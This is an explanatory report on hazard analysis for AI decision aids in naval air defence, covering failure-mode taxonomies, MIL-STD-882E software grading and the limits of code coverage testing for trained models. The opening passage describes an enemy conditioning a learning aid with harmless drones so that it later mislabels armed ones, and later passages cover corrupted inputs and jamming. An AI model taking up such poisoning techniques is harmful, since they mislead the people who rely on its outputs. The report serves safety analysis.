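An enemy could trick the aid into mistaking an armed swarm for a harmless one. Cruz and colleagues describe an adversary that keeps sending small groups of surveillance drones until the model associates them with safety, and then sends armed drones of similar size and appearance. This works during a patrol only if the aid keeps learning from what it observes. If developers freeze the model before fielding it, the enemy has to wait until they train the next version on the patrol's recordings, but the deception could then affect every ship that receives the update.

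The tree for attacks on harmless drones applies to fewer cases than its title suggests. The team write that such an attack may not be a safety concern in itself, but could provoke retaliation that kills people. This is reasonable for a surveillance drone but would be badly wrong for a damaged allied aircraft or an airliner, where the attack itself kills people. A programme would have to rebuild the tree before using it for aircraft with crews.

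*Safety in AI-Enabled Warfare Decision Aids* (Johnson, 2022) presents results on a similar problem from a thesis by Daniel Edwards, who simulated a ship defending itself against drone swarms with a laser. The ship won 106 of 161 battles (66%) when it shot at the closest drone first, and 100 of 112 (89%) when it shot at the armed drone first. Shooting the armed drone first helps only if the crew can tell which drone is armed, and the destroyer's aid in the scenario gets this wrong.

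The thesis also tested three machine-learning algorithms on predicting whether the ship would win. For the armed-drone rule, they were right in 27, 32 and 33 of 34 test battles (79%, 94% and 97%), but a program that always predicted victory would have been right about 89% of the time. The most dangerous error is to predict a win in a battle that the ship loses, and the algorithms made it three times, twice and once respectively. If losses were as common in the test as in all 112 battles, only about four of the 34 were losses, and even the most accurate algorithm missed about a quarter of them. Thirty-four battles are too few to rank the algorithms, but the results show why overall accuracy is a poor guide when the outcome that matters is rare.

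### Strategic and tactical aids that disagree

In the third scenario, US forces defend an airfield at a forward base. Patriot batteries protect the airfield, a longer-range missile-defence system called THAAD covers the base and a nearby city, and fighters patrol overhead. Enemy bombers launch cruise missiles from beyond the range of the local sensors, but early-warning radars elsewhere detect the threats. A strategic aid, which plans for the whole region, assigns the bombers to the airfield's tactical aid, which selects the cruise missiles instead.

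```
An enemy attack on the airfield succeeds
├── The defenders do not address the threat
│   ├── Strategic aid
│   │   ├── Cannot process the tactical aid's disagreement
│   │   └── Updates its recommendation too late
│   └── Tactical side
│       ├── Mistrusts the strategic aid's recommendation
│       ├── Lacks an adequate procedure for disagreeing
│       └── Does not report its own response
└── The defenders engage but do not neutralise the threat
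    ├── Strategic aid recommends ineffective forces
    └── Tactical side chooses ineffective forces
```

Cruz and colleagues call this problem "bias". They compare it to research on decision trees, in which an algorithm stops searching for larger trees once it finds a small one that fits its data. By analogy, the tactical aid accounts for only a small part of the battle.

The label is unhelpful because the scenario can occur without either aid being biased. The strategic aid's assessment that the bombers can launch more missiles may be correct, and so may the tactical aid's assessment that the missiles already in the air will arrive first. The airfield is in danger because the aids have different objectives and nobody has decided which one takes priority. More representative training data would not fix that. The team's own classification supports this reading, since it lists six of the seven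 failure modes as operational and only one as an AI programming failure.

An analyst using STPA would probably draw the two aids and their commanders as separate controllers of the same weapons, and would then ask what happens when both give commands or when each leaves the threat to the other. The tree's unreported response covers part of this, but the tree does not include two commanders firing at the same bomber while the missiles get through.

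### What the 29 failure modes have in common

Cruz and colleagues combined the three scenarios in one comparison. Recounting its entries gives these totals:

| Scenario | Failure modes | Operational | AI programming | Human-machine | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrusted missile-defence advice | 13 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Ship and drone swarm | 9 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Disagreeing aids | 7 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
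| All | 29 | 19 | 15 | 8 | 2 |

The counts for each type add up to 44 because 14 of the failure modes belong to more than one type. For example, an operator's delay over conflicting recommendations is classed as an operational, AI programming and human-machine failure.

These totals depend heavily on the choice of scenarios, so they don't show that operational failures are the most common kind in practice. More than half of the AI programming failures come from the ship scenario, which the team designed around training data. That scenario has no human-machine failures, although the crew could have looked at the approaching swarm and disagreed with the aid. A scenario about a tired crew that approves everything would have made the human-machine column longer.

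The list also mixes causes with their results. For example, outdated data on enemy tactics can cause the aid to misidentify a swarm and then recommend an ineffective engagement, but the list has separate entries for the data and the recommendation. Fixing the data might remove several entries at once.

The list includes only two adversarial failures, which is very few for a study of war. One is a leak of training data, and the other is outdated data on enemy weapons, which can happen without any attack on the aid. The team discusses the trick with the surveillance drones but doesn't list it, and the list also omits jamming and forged radar tracks. This is surprising because the literature review includes adversaries among the four challenges it takes from Johnson's *Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021). Enemy action may be the largest gap in the list, because an enemy would look for failures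 the defenders had not prepared for.

All 29 failure modes involve the "communicate" function, and 16 involve no other. Six also affect "sense", five "kill assessment" and four "engage". Cruz and colleagues use "communicate" to cover the aid's calculations, the ranking of threats, the operator's judgement and the final choice of a course of action, as well as sending messages. Their conclusion that communication is imperative therefore does not imply that better radios and networks would solve most of the problems.

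The result is almost inevitable once "communicate" includes the decision, because a decision aid affects a battle through its advice. A sensing error becomes a failure of the aid only when it changes that advice. All three scenarios also concern recommendations. In the more general list, for which the team also considered launchers and sensors, only seven of the 30 concerns belong to "communicate".

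A finer division of the kill chain would be more informative. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Methods for Use in Kill Chain Functions* (Burns, Collier and colleagues, 2021), another Naval Postgraduate School student project, uses 28 functions. Its purpose was to match AI methods to tasks, but safety analysts could use the same division to distinguish a track that never reached the operator from a threat that the aid ranked too low. Cruz and colleagues link each failure to numbered subfunctions, but inconsistently. Their detailed scenario tables connect no failures to kill assessment, while the comparison connects five. They also leave faulty basic algorithms out of "sense", although the tree lists them as a cause of misidentification. The finding about "communicate" is the same in both sets of tables, so it is more reliable than the smaller counts.

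### Johnson's failures and root causes

Bonnie Johnson, who advised the students, developed a separate taxonomy as part of the larger project. The poster by Johnson and colleagues divides failures into faulty recommendations, problems between people and machines, and attacks on the system, rather than following the kill chain. Comparing this taxonomy with the students' 29 failure modes shows gaps in both.

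| Kind of failure | What the taxonomy includes | What the 29 failure modes include |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty recommendation | Biased, skewed or uncertain predictions | Meaningless patterns and wrong calculations, but nothing on badly reported uncertainty |
| People and machines | Operators distrust, over-trust, ignore or misunderstand the aid, or introduce errors | Distrust, delay and limited training, but not over-trust |
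| Attack | An enemy controls the system, corrupts it, shuts it down or steals information | Leaked training data, but not takeover or jamming |

The list of failures includes none caused by over-reliance, so neither the comparison nor the risk scores based on it include one. This omission matters most for the warship, whose operator may shoot down an ally by accepting a false label. Cruz and colleagues do discuss over-reliance in their conclusions, using the example of the USS Vincennes, a cruiser that shot down an airliner and killed everyone on board. They cite an analysis that attributes the shootdown to overconfidence in the ship's combat system and a poor interface.

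The taxonomy also lists root causes. Some arise before deployment, when developers collect data and train the model. The data may be biased, corrupted, mislabelled or incomplete, or it may leave out unusual situations. The developers may choose an unsuitable algorithm or have no criterion for how much data is enough. They may train the model with the wrong cost function, the formula that determines how heavily each kind of error counts.

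Several of these causes could produce the same failure. If the destroyer's aid labels an armed swarm harmless, the training data might contain no small armed swarms, or someone might have labelled a recording of one "surveillance". Or the data might be good, but the cost function might penalise a missed attack no more than a false alarm. The operator would see the same wrong label in each case, so developers could not work out where to look from a failure-mode list that recorded only the label.

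Other root causes appear after deployment, including errors in live data, situations too complex for the aid, advice that operators cannot understand, operator mistakes and enemy deception. Johnson also puts overfitting in this group, where a model matches its training examples very closely but does poorly on new ones. Overfitting arises during training and becomes visible in use, so a programme that left all "deployment" causes to the operators would miss its best chance to find it, which comes before deployment.

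The taxonomy is a checklist and, like the students' list, is loose in places. It lists "trust issues" as a root cause and lost trust as a failure, which does not explain why trust was lost. The poster also counts the system's detection of a tired or inattentive operator as a human-machine failure, though that sounds like a useful safeguard. Johnson and colleagues explain that the larger project drew on literature, discussions with experts and analysis of imagined situations. Like the students' list, it gives no frequencies.

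The taxonomy's most important omission is timing. A correct recommendation that arrives after the last moment to fire would have no obvious place in it, because the recommendation is not biased, skewed or uncertain, and an enemy need not have interfered with it. The students' list covers timing better, with seven of its 29 failure modes explicitly concerning late advice, updates or decisions.

### Which failures does speed make worse?

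Larwood and colleagues say that short decision times increase the risk of failure. The effect is greatest for failures that people could have corrected with more time, and for advice that is useful only briefly. Other failures don't depend on decision time. For example, a launcher with a broken motor will not fire whether the crew has ten seconds or ten minutes.

**Late advice.** Suppose the warship has 50 seconds between detecting an aircraft and the last moment to fire. The aid takes ten seconds to produce a recommendation, which leaves the operator 40. If the target is a faster missile, the total might fall to 25 seconds. The aid still takes ten, so the operator has only 15. Halving the warning time has cut the operator's time by more than 60%. The aid's delay might therefore pass a test against older threats but become dangerous when the enemy fields a faster weapon.

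Delays can also cause failure after the ship fires. Suppose each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting and the shots are independent. If there is time for two shots, the chance that both miss is 9%. If a late report of the first miss leaves no time for a second shot, the chance of failure is 30%. Two of the 30 general concerns are that the message about a miss arrives late and that the whole kill-assessment loop takes too long to allow another shot. In a slow engagement, these delays might not affect the outcome.

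**Stale advice** is a recommendation that was right when the aid made it but is wrong by the time the operator approves it. One example is the allied fighter that moves close to the target during the aid's ten-second delay. Cruz and colleagues describe another, in which the time to act on the original recommendation passes, a different response becomes best, and the aid does not notify the user.

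The faster a target moves, the sooner data on its position becomes inaccurate. In ten seconds, an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second moves 2.5 kilometres, and a missile flying at 1,000 metres a second moves 10 kilometres. If designers had the aid recommend a response after five seconds instead of ten, fewer recommendations would be late or based on outdated data. But the aid would have less evidence for classifying the target, so more recommendations would be wrong.

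Errors can pass down the chain because each function in the engagement model uses the output of the one before it. If "sense" labels a damaged ally hostile, "communicate" may rank it as the most urgent threat and "engage" will assign an interceptor. "Kill assessment" then checks only whether the interceptor destroyed its target, not whether the target was an enemy, so it would report the death of the allied crew as a success.

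People can interrupt this sequence if they have time to call the aircraft again, consult another ship or compare a second radar. Suppose each of these three checks would independently catch half of the false labels. One false label in eight gets through if the crew has time for all three checks, and half get through if it has time for only one. But the checks may not be independent, since another ship using the same aid could repeat the same mistake. In that case, more than one in eight would get through even if the crew completed all three.

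An operator who distrusts good advice is most dangerous in a fast engagement, where doubt leads to a missed decision. An intercontinental missile flies for roughly half an hour, so a well-prepared staff might have a few minutes to work out why the aid's recommendation differs from theirs. On the warship, the same discussion could use up all 40 seconds.

Over-trust is missing from the students' list of 29 failures. An operator who approved every recommendation immediately would cause none of the listed delays and would never conflict with the aid. A programme that measured safety by how many of the 29 failures it had removed could therefore end up rewarding quick, uncritical approval. This would look safer in all three scenarios but make the destruction of the damaged ally more likely.

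If warning is very short, the crew may have to switch to a more automated mode, which the students' "communicate" function allows for. Operators' hesitation and distrust would then no longer delay the shot, but a wrong label would go straight to the launcher. Johnson lists a poor decision in automated mode as a separate failure.

Cruz and colleagues open their study with a fictional example in which a young officer hesitates over a warning of an incoming missile, and the ship's AI fires a laser and destroys it. The story presents this as a success, which it is if the warning was correct, but the officer had no time to check.

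## How is software that only advises ranked for risk?

Once analysts have listed the failures, a programme has to decide how much analysis and testing each piece of software needs. US defence programmes do this under MIL-STD-882E, which ranks mishaps by severity and probability but grades software by severity and how much control it has over the hazard. Decision aids fit this scheme awkwardly because they control nothing until a person acts on their advice.

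### The eight-step process

The Department of Defense sets out eight steps, and a programme can go back to earlier ones as it learns more:

1. Document the safety approach, including the requirements that apply and a system for tracking hazards.
2. Identify hazards in the hardware, the software and their interfaces with people.
3. Assess the severity and probability of each possible mishap.
4. Identify ways to reduce the risk and estimate how much each would help.
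5. Choose among them and put them in place.
6. Check that they are in place and that they work.
7. Obtain formal acceptance of the remaining risk before exposing anyone to it.
8. Keep tracking hazards after fielding, as the users, software and missions change.

A contract can cite the standard without naming any particular analysis. The contractor must then follow only the definitions and general requirements, which include these eight steps and the software grades. Functional hazard analysis is an optional task, which leaves a gap because the standard's guidance relies on it to find the software functions that need a grade.

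### Severity, probability and exposure

In step 3, analysts read the risk from the matrix of severity against probability. Severity rarely separates one weapons hazard from another, because any death makes a mishap Catastrophic. The next category, Critical, covers outcomes such as a permanent partial disability or injuries that put at least three people in hospital. Probability therefore does most of the work. An appendix offers these numerical ranges as an example:

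| Level | Probability of the mishap |
|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more |
| Probable | From 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| Occasional | From 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| Remote | From 1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,000 |
| Improbable | Less than 1 in 1 million |

In the warship's fault tree, the estimate for one combination of causes crossed one of these boundaries depending on whether the causes were independent. If they were, the estimate was one allied aircraft in 20,000, which is Remote and makes the risk Serious. If they were not, it was one in 400, which is Occasional and makes the risk High.

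The exposure period matters just as much. If the ship meets 1,000 allied aircraft during its service life, even one mishap per 20,000 aircraft means an expected 0.05 mishaps per ship. That counts as Probable, so the risk is High again. The Department of the Air Force (2026), in safety rules for one of its test complexes, treats a hazard probability as meaningless unless analysts tie it to a specific exposure period. MIL-STD-882E requires programmes to document their numerical definitions, so a reviewer should at least be able to see which period the analysts chose.

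### Why software gets a separate grade

The Department of Defense does not let programmes rank software by severity and probability alone. It considers the probability that a single software function will fail "difficult at best" to determine, and says this probability cannot be based on historical data.

A navy can run 1,000 pumps until they fail and use the record to predict how the next 1,000 will behave. Software, unlike a pump, does not wear out. A programming error produces the same wrong result whenever the triggering input arrives, so the failure rate depends on how often that input occurs. Developers also write most military software for one application, so there is seldom a record from similar programs.

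The standard requires the separate grade even for a trained classifier, whose developers can measure an error rate on recorded tracks.

Smith's briefing *MIL-STD-882E* (2012) describes the grading in four steps. Analysts start with a hazard and its severity. They decide how much control the software has over that hazard, which gives the software control category. They combine the category with the severity to get the software criticality index, and the index determines the level of rigor, meaning the analysis and testing the software needs. Finally, they use the results to reassess the risk of the mishap.

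The five control categories are, in simplified form:

| Category | Name | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware with no possibility of safe detection and intervention |
| 2 | Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately |
| 3 | Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or supplies information for critical decisions, with redundant and independent safeguards in both cases |
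| 4 | Influential | Supplies information about lesser harms, with no need for the operator to act to avoid a mishap |
| 5 | No safety impact | Has no control over anything significant to safety and supplies no information about it |

Combining the category with the severity of the hazard gives the index, where 1 demands the most work:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
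|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each index then sets a minimum amount of work:

| Index | What the programme must analyse | Safety testing | Risk to record if the work is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | In-depth | High |
| 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | In-depth | Serious |
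| 3 | Requirements and architecture | In-depth | Medium |
| 4 | Nothing | Safety-specific | Low |
| 5 | Nothing | None | Not a safety matter |

The index shows how thoroughly the programme must examine software before claiming it is safe. It is not a risk level, and software with index 1 may turn out to be very safe, though it needs more thorough examination. If the programme leaves that work incomplete, its manager must either pay to finish it or seek formal acceptance of the risk in the last column.

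The standard describes the work for each index in one sentence, so two contractors could do very different amounts of it and both claim to comply. Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) fills in the detail with 13 main tasks, from writing a management plan to reviewing changes after fielding. The guide says a safety programme is likely to be inadequate if the contract does not define the developer's tasks. It also tells buyers to require a functional hazard analysis, which would close the gap in the standard. Buyers and developers may adapt its detailed table of tasks if both agree.

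*Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) finds that MIL-STD-882E still does little to define which mitigation strategies suit which level of risk, and proposes borrowing from the car industry's safety standard.

### Does a recommender belong in category 2, 3 or 4?

Three of the categories have a passage on software that supplies information. The Department of Defense words them as follows:

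- Category 2 includes software that "displays safety-significant information requiring immediate operator entity to execute a predetermined action" against a mishap or hazard. A fault or delay in the software "will allow, or fail to prevent, mishap occurrence".
- Category 3 includes software that produces "information of a safety-critical nature used to make critical decisions". Around that software there must also be "several redundant, independent fault tolerant mechanisms for each hazardous condition", a requirement that extends to detection and display.
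- Category 4 is for "information of a safety-related nature used to make decisions by the operator". The software also "does not require operator action to avoid a mishap".

Category 4, "Influential", covers software that produces "safety-related" information, which the standard defines as involving only Marginal or Negligible harm. A wrong label on the warship can kill people, so the information is "safety-critical" and Category 4 does not fit, even though its name suits software that only advises.

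The definitions seem to rule out category 4 for a Catastrophic hazard, yet the index table has an entry for that combination. A contractor could argue that the entry would be pointless if category 4 never applied, but would have the weaker case because the definitions are mandatory. The objection is worth anticipating because category 4 would save the contractor a lot of work. The aid would get index 3, with no analysis of its design or code.

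The phrase about operator action doesn't settle the category either. If the aid labels an ally hostile, the operator can avoid the mishap by doing nothing, so on a literal reading of this phrase alone, the labelling function would qualify for category 4. If the aid labels an attacker friendly, the operator has to act quickly to save the ship, so the same function would not qualify.

Whether an aid belongs in category 3 depends on the mechanisms around it. A person's approval alone is not enough, because the category's passage on information requires several independent mechanisms. The other passage, on software that issues a command for someone else to complete, also requires redundant, independent mechanisms. Designers would therefore gain nothing by having the aid prepare the launch order and leaving the operator to confirm it.

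Category 2 seems to be written for alarms. For example, a screen shows that the pressure in a tank is too high, and the operator opens a valve, as the procedure requires. A warning of an attack fits this pattern well, because firing is the prepared response and a late or missing warning lets the attacker through. A false "hostile" label fits less well, because the prepared response then causes the harm. Category 2 is still the closest match for an aid without independent safeguards, since category 3 requires them and category 4 excludes lethal consequences.

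The passage on timing is hard to interpret. For category 2, the standard assumes that "the time available does not exceed the time required" for an adequate response. Taken literally, this means the operator has no time to spare and may have too little. The intended meaning may be the opposite, that the operator has enough time. In that case, an aid that left the operator too little time would fit none of the three passages on information, and a cautious analyst would move it up to category 1. The move would change the index only for a Critical hazard. For a Catastrophic hazard, both categories give index 1.

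The category can also change with use. The standard assigns a category to each software function in the context of the system's behaviour, so one aid can have several. If the crew can switch to a mode that sends the aid's recommendation straight to the launcher, the recommending function gains control over hardware and belongs in category 1 or 2. A cautious programme would categorise the function for that mode even if crews rarely use it.

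Older software can also become more dangerous when it is connected to a new system. A classifier that sorted recordings for analysts ashore might have had no safety impact, but if a navy feeds its labels to an air-defence screen, a wrong label could get people killed. The standard calls for programmes to reconsider the categories of older functions when they join a larger system of systems.

### Grading the 40-second decision twice

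In the first version of the example, the warship has several safeguards that do not use the aid's label. The ship guards against a false "hostile" label by comparing the aircraft's position with allied flight plans and getting a separate identification from another ship. An interlock, a device that blocks an action in unsafe conditions, prevents fire into the corridor that returning allied aircraft use. The safeguards against a missed attacker are a simple alarm for any aircraft that comes too close, a second crew member watching the raw radar picture, and warnings from the other ship. These checks all finish within ten seconds, so the operator has 30 seconds to consider any disagreement.

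The ship needs both sets of safeguards because category 3 requires them for each hazardous condition. A flight-plan check that begins only after a "hostile" label would not catch an attacker the aid had labelled friendly. The safeguards must also be independent in practice, so the programme should not count the other ship's identification as independent if that ship uses the same aid.

In the second version, the operator has only the aid's screen and a radio. The aircraft has not answered, and another ship would take a minute to reply, so the operator has no other way to catch a wrong label within 40 seconds.

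A wrong label could kill in either version, so the hazard is Catastrophic in both:

| | Independent checks and time to use them | No independent checks in time |
|---|---|---|
| Control category | 3 | 2 |
| Criticality index | 2 | 1 |
| Analyse requirements | Yes | Yes |
| Analyse architecture | Yes | Yes |
| Analyse design | Yes | Yes |
| Analyse code | No | Yes |
| Safety testing | In-depth | In-depth |
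| Risk to record if the work is incomplete | Serious | High |

The required work differs by only one task, the analysis of code. For the warship, analysing the requirements might show that nobody specified what the aid should do with an aircraft unlike its training data. Analysing the architecture might show that the aid and the flight-plan check take positions from the same radar feed, so one fault could make both fail. A review of the design might show that the screen hides the age of the data.

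Reading the code could reveal a programming error that puts one aircraft's label beside another. It would do much less to explain why a trained classifier mislabels a damaged ally, because the cause lies in parameters learned in training. The additional task for index 1 is therefore better suited to finding the display error in the warship's fault tree than the classification error.

Any software in the interlock or the proximity alarm also needs a grade, because the standard treats an item as safety-critical if a programme may use it to mitigate a Catastrophic or Critical hazard. A programme might therefore avoid code analysis for the aid but have to do it for the interlock.

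The Department of the Air Force has removed the incentive to argue over categories 2 and 3 at its test complex. The local rules treat Serious software risk as High, so software with index 2 gets code analysis, as software with index 1 does. They treat Serious risk from other sources as Medium. These rules apply to test facilities, not warships, but a weapons programme could adopt the same policy. MIL-STD-882E allows tailored tables with formal approval, and its guidance recommends that tailored tables require at least as much work as the originals.

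### How the grade feeds back into risk

When the analysis and testing are complete, the programme reassesses the risk of the mishap itself. An appendix of the standard, which is guidance only, suggests rating a software defect by the number of independent barriers left between it and a Catastrophic or Critical mishap. The risk is High if no barrier remains, Serious if one remains, Medium if two remain and Low if three remain.

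The appendix counts a human action as a barrier, just as it does an interlock. In the second version of the warship example, a defect that mislabels allies would therefore be Serious if analysts counted the operator's approval as a barrier. It would be High if they counted only interlocks, and the appendix supports either reading.

At the test complex, the Department of the Air Force gives less credit for human action. Its rules cite a human error probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 for safety-critical applications. A programme that relies on human action as a major safeguard must rate the mishap's probability as Occasional or higher. In the Department of Defense's matrix, a fatal mishap rated Occasional is a High risk. A navy that applied this rule to the second version could not use the operator's approval to lower the risk to Serious.

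### What has changed since 2012?

Smith reports that the wording of the control categories came from a joint-services software safety handbook published in August 2010, before deep learning had become common in military research. The standard followed in 2012 and has been amended only once, by Change 1, the civilian-harm amendment of September 2023.

According to Hales, the plan behind Change 1 called for safety reviews to consider features such as the ability to abort a weapon after launch, which would give the warship's crew a chance to correct a mistaken approval. But the amended text that Hales reproduces refers only to civilian-harm requirements in general. The remaining changes were minor, such as updating a reference to acquisition rules and making the language of one section contractually binding. None of the listed changes concerns AI, the control categories or the criticality index.

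A few weeks later, in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, Green (2023) told a defence conference that MIL-STD-882E contained no guidance on AI or machine learning. These were his own views, but the list of amendments in Hales is consistent with them.

In the standard, "autonomous" describes how much control software has and whether anything can intervene, which has little to do with AI. A simple timer that opens a dangerous valve could be in category 1, while a neural network that recommends an attack could be in category 3. USD(R&E), the Pentagon's research and engineering office, lists a separate safety guide for unmanned systems, but a decision aid on a crewed ship is not an unmanned system.

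The US Air Force, which maintains the standard, had already tried to address AI. Its Materiel Command drafted a successor, MIL-STD-882F, in January 2021, according to Green. The cover letter called the existing guidance on machine learning and AI "woefully lacking" and pointed out that software safety analysis had long assumed deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input. The draft included a separate but unfinished criticality index for AI. In August 2023 officials were considering additions such as level-of-rigor tasks for AI and a plan for managing safety data.

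The draft does not seem to have led directly to a new edition. In 2021 the Department of Defense set up a working group to decide whether to revise the standard, cancel it or adopt one from outside government. Hales reports that the group identified 31 outside standards for possible evaluation, found only one worth considering in detail, and rejected it in December 2022. One reason was that it gave too little guidance on analysing hazards that involve hardware, software and people.

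By October 2024 the working group's technical team had identified 62 gaps in MIL-STD-882E, according to a briefing from the Pentagon's research and engineering office (DeLuca and Vega, 2024, *MIL-STD-882E*). The briefing does not list the gaps, so it is unclear how many concern AI. More than three years after the first draft, 882F was still only a possibility. If the working group recommended a revision and senior officials approved it, the Air Force would prepare 882F in increments and then decide what to include in 882G.

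The Department of Defense does not appear to have issued a successor to MIL-STD-882E with Change 1. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), a commercial catalogue entry, lists Change 1 as the current version, although such entries can be out of date. The Air Force's test-complex rules, dated 1 May 2026, are better evidence. They cite MIL-STD-882E with Change 1 and reprint the five control categories almost unchanged, except that letters replace the numbers. A programme that grades a decision aid under these rules still has to fit a trained model into categories from 2010.

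## What changes when the advice comes from a trained model?

*Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards, 2021) examines whether analysts can still use MIL-STD-882E when a trained model performs the dangerous function. Three US Navy engineers wrote it with funding from the Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity, which makes risk decisions about the Navy's use of weapons. They found that analysts can identify and grade such functions in the usual way. But the highest grade requires an analysis of the code, and that analysis reveals little about what a model has learned.

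### A mission planner and two delivery robots

The engineers invented a system that combines several kinds of machine learning, and based its design on research under way at naval commands. A mission planner chooses routes for two robots. The robots ride in pickup trucks part of the way, then walk the rest by following GPS waypoints. Near the destination, a switch transfers navigation to an image-recognition network that searches for the side profile of one particular person. Both robots must deliver their packages at the same moment, because the recipient will not wait for the second. The packages are hazardous, so giving one to the wrong person is a Catastrophic mishap.

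The delivery resembles a coordinated missile strike, with waypoints, a "seeker" and simultaneous arrival, although the engineers never describe it that way. The image network has the same weakness as the warship's classifier. Its developers have some real pictures of recipients but simulate most of the training images, including the rain, buildings and night lighting. Real streets may look different from the simulated ones, and some passers-by may resemble the recipient.

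The mission planner is closer to a decision aid. One algorithm selects a statistical model suited to the mission, another estimates missing data, and a third looks for the best response to the worst case. An optimisation program then picks the robots and routes. When the engineers published, they had finished analysing the design but were still building the software, so their findings come from that analysis and earlier research, and include no failure rates.

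### Which functions count as AI?

A contractor could avoid extra scrutiny by calling a model "statistics". Nagy and Sivapragasam therefore ignore the label and award one point for each of these features:

- The developers built the algorithm from approximations, such as simulated data, and not from an equation that accurately describes the physics.
- They built it from a sample of cases, and not from every case it could ever meet.

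A function with at least one point is an "AI Type" and needs extra analysis. On the warship, an accurate formula for an aircraft's range scores zero. The track classifier gets a point because nobody has recorded every aircraft the ship might meet, and gets a second point if its developers added simulated tracks.

The rule also applies to software that few people would call AI, such as a curve that an engineer fits by hand to 20 test firings. This is sensible, because the curve can be wrong between or beyond those firings, just as a model can be wrong about unfamiliar aircraft. But the score adds little, because a score of two leads to the same steps as a score of one, and a small classifier could score as high as a network with billions of parameters.

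### Six recommendations

Three of the study's recommendations add columns to the functional hazard analysis. The others concern the subsystem hazard analysis, a later, more detailed look at how one part of the system could cause harm.

1. Score each safety-significant function and name its algorithm. If it is a deep neural network, ask whether there is enough training data and whether the developers considered a simpler model.
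2. Ask whether ordinary code could do the job, perhaps by dividing the cases into smaller groups.
3. Justify the function's autonomy. Record whether a person or conventional technology can check the model and, if not, record its weaknesses, the source of its data and any plans for outside review.
4. Record the subsystem's hazards in a table similar to the one for other software.
5. Add a "focus" column to the table of rigor tasks, and ask how corrupted inputs would affect the model.
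6. Ask how the developers gathered, organised and managed the training data.

The second recommendation can eliminate the problem. If allied aircraft return through a known corridor, a programmer can write a rule that blocks any recommendation to fire into it. The rule needs no training data, and a reviewer can read it.

### Bad inputs to a small classifier

The engineers' worked example is the algorithm that selects a statistical model for the mission. It takes 17 attributes of the situation and assigns the mission to one of five classes. They used a Naive Bayes classifier, which is simple enough to keep attention on the safety questions. For each class, it calculates a score:

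score = P(class) × P(value 1 | class) × … × P(value 17 | class)

P(class) is how common the class was in the training data. Each of the other terms is how common an observed value was within that class. The classifier picks the class with the highest score.

A corrupted value can do more damage here than a missing one. Suppose 16 attributes, together with P(class), favour the correct class over a rival by 20 to 1. The last attribute arrives corrupted, with a value 100 times more common in the rival class. The odds become 5 to 1 in favour of the rival, and the planner chooses the wrong class. If the value had been missing, the planner could have omitted that term and kept the odds at 20 to 1 for the correct class.

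For each interface that feeds the model, such as a message from another program or a database query, Nagy and Sivapragasam ask six questions:

1. Would corrupted data create variations that the model needs more training to handle?
2. Would the training data then become more complex, or have to come from different sources?
3. Will the developers consider these variations when they choose an algorithm?
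4. Will they need many more training examples?
5. Will it be difficult to find or create enough of them?
6. How confident are they that the new examples represent real corruption?

The last question is the hardest. The warship's developers could delete altitudes at random from their recordings, but an enemy's jamming might shift every altitude in the same direction. A model that performs well with altitudes missing could still fail when the enemy jams the radar.

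All six questions lead towards more training, although it is often easier to stop bad data before it reaches the model. For example, a simple range check can reject a message that puts an aircraft at 90,000 metres. The study's separate list of good practices does include a question about whether such filters exist. Range checks cannot catch plausible errors, such as an altitude of 3,000 metres for an aircraft at 9,000.

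The engineers also ask whether the simulations cover the conditions of the mission, whether each class has enough attributes for the algorithm to learn, and whether those attributes are independent within each class, as naive Bayes assumes. Suppose an aircraft's speed and its engine heat each favour "hostile" by 10 to 1. The classifier multiplies these ratios to get 100 to 1. But if fast aircraft always run hot, the heat adds no new evidence, so the correct figure is still 10 to 1 and the operator would see far more confidence than the data justifies.

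If a value never occurred with some class in training, the classifier estimates its probability for that class as zero, which makes the class's whole score zero whatever the other 16 attributes show. Developers prevent this by adding a small number, called alpha, to every count. Alpha determines how the classifier treats cases absent from its training data, but a reviewer could not tell from the code alone whether its value is right.

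### Why testing every branch is not enough

Nagy and Sivapragasam found no gap in how functional hazard analysis identifies which functions matter. A wrong "hostile" label can get an allied crew killed whether it comes from a neural network or from rules a programmer wrote, so the severity, control category and criticality index are the same in both cases.

The gap appears at index 1, where the programme must also analyse the code. A common method is structural coverage testing, which measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. Statement coverage requires the tests to run every line, and branch coverage requires them to produce every outcome of every decision. Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, also requires them to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

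Suppose a programmer writes a rule that recommends engaging an aircraft only if it sends no identification, is approaching and is within range. The three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| No identification | Approaching | Within range | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Engage |
| No | Yes | Yes | Do not engage |
| Yes | No | Yes | Do not engage |
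| Yes | Yes | No | Do not engage |

If the programmer had typed "or" instead of one of the "ands", at least one test would give the wrong result. The method works well here because the code contains the rule, and the tester knows what the rule should do.

The code that runs a simple neural network looks more like this:

```
for each layer:
    for each unit in the layer:
        total = sum of (parameter × input) + offset
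        if total > 0: output = total
        otherwise:    output = 0
choose the label with the highest final score
```

The main decision in the network's code is whether a unit's total is greater than zero. A network has so many units that a single radar track would probably produce both outcomes, and a few more tracks would cover the choice of label. Because the decision has only one condition, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires nothing beyond branch coverage. The programme could report complete coverage after a handful of tests.

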